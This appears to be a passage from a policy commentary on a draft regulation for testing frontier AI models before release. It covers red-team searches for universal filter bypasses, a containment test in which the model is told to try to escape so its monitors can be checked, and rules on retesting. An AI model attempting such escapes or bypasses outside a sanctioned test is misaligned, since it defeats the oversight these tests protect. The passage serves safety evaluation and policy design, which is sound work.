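The filter test lasts 3,000 hours because a shorter one would prove too little. If testers could find a universal bypass once every 1,000 hours on average, they would have only a 5% chance of finding none in 3,000. A system with one bypass every 30,000 hours would pass about 90% of the time. Fifty testers could finish in 60 hours each, so the test would add little to the delay. The 3,000 harmful requests similarly provide good evidence that fewer than one in 1,000 would succeed.

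Only a universal bypass counts as an automatic failure. The bypass behind the June 2026 suspension gave no more help than weaker models already on sale. The regulator could assess narrower bypasses on the severity scale proposed by Anthropic and its partners. The regulator would treat a narrower bypass as a failure if it took attackers well beyond existing tools and someone could turn it into an attack on the first or second try.

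To test containment, the testers tell the model to try to escape from the environment in which it will run. This shows whether the monitors work, even if nobody knows how often the model would misbehave on its own. If the monitors catch all of 300 attempts, they probably miss fewer than 1% of attempts of that kind. The test can't cover escape methods that nobody has thought of, so the testers should add new methods at each review.

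The repair condition has a time limit because of what happened in California. If owners actually had to repair their software first, the model could wait forever for people the developer doesn't control. The ninety-day limit matches the time that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a company before publishing the details of a flaw.

#### Who runs the tests

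In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that qualified outsiders test powerful models for four kinds of danger, including cyberattacks. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. The government could then block a release, subject to protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

The draft goes further by having the regulator choose the testers. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers chosen. But Anthropic still selects them, and a reviewer who wants to be selected again has a reason to be lenient. If the regulator charged the developer and paid the testers, the public wouldn't have to fund the tests and the testers wouldn't depend on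 the developer's goodwill.

Developers' own testers may be better at finding weaknesses than outsiders. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal of building an internal method that matches or beats the combined findings of its bug bounty participants. The company reported in October that an automated system had achieved this for its biological weapons filters. If a developer has such a system for cyberattacks, the outside testers should get to use it. Otherwise they could spend 3,000 hours missing a flaw that the developer could find in an afternoon. Before their hours count, the testers should also have to find weaknesses that the regulator has planted in a practice version.

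#### The review date and repeated failures

The review date gives everyone a reason to finish the work, much as the planned meeting did for recombinant DNA. Reaching that date does not automatically allow the model's release, because the developer could then simply wait for it without finishing the work. The regulator must publish the results of each review, even if the model fails, so that outsiders can see whether the safeguards are improving.

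Without a penalty for retesting, a developer could keep trying until it passed by luck. Suppose it changes nothing, and its filters still allow one universal bypass every 1,000 hours. It has about a 5% chance of passing one 3,000-hour test, but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. If the test length doubles each time, to 6,000 and then 12,000 hours, the chance of passing at least one stays close to 5%.

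Three failures are good reason to doubt the developer's forecasts, and repeating the same plan would risk the endless short delays that arose under ALARP. The developer could narrow the release by having its filters send more cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, including some that are probably harmless, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It could also abandon the weights and start again with a successor, or propose new work and explain why it should succeed where the earlier work failed.

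#### Who may extend the delay or give up the model

A developer is more likely to end a delay too early, and a regulator is more likely to keep it going too long. People will blame the regulator for a disaster it allowed but will rarely notice the benefits it prevented. Under the draft, the developer therefore cannot end the delay by itself, and the regulator must explain every extension after the first. Switzerland's parliament faced no such requirement. The regulator must give 60 days' notice before changing the tests, and may not relax them merely because lost sales have grown.

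The developer may drop this model whenever it likes, because users can wait for a successor. Forgoing the model's level of capability is a larger step that affects everyone who might have used it, so the draft leaves that decision to the government, which must decide openly and give its reasons. The one-year deadline is meant to force that decision. If the regulator or the government misses the deadline, the model stays unreleased, but the developer can ask a court to order a decision. A model could still stay off the market for many years under these rules, but only if someone had accepted responsibility for that.
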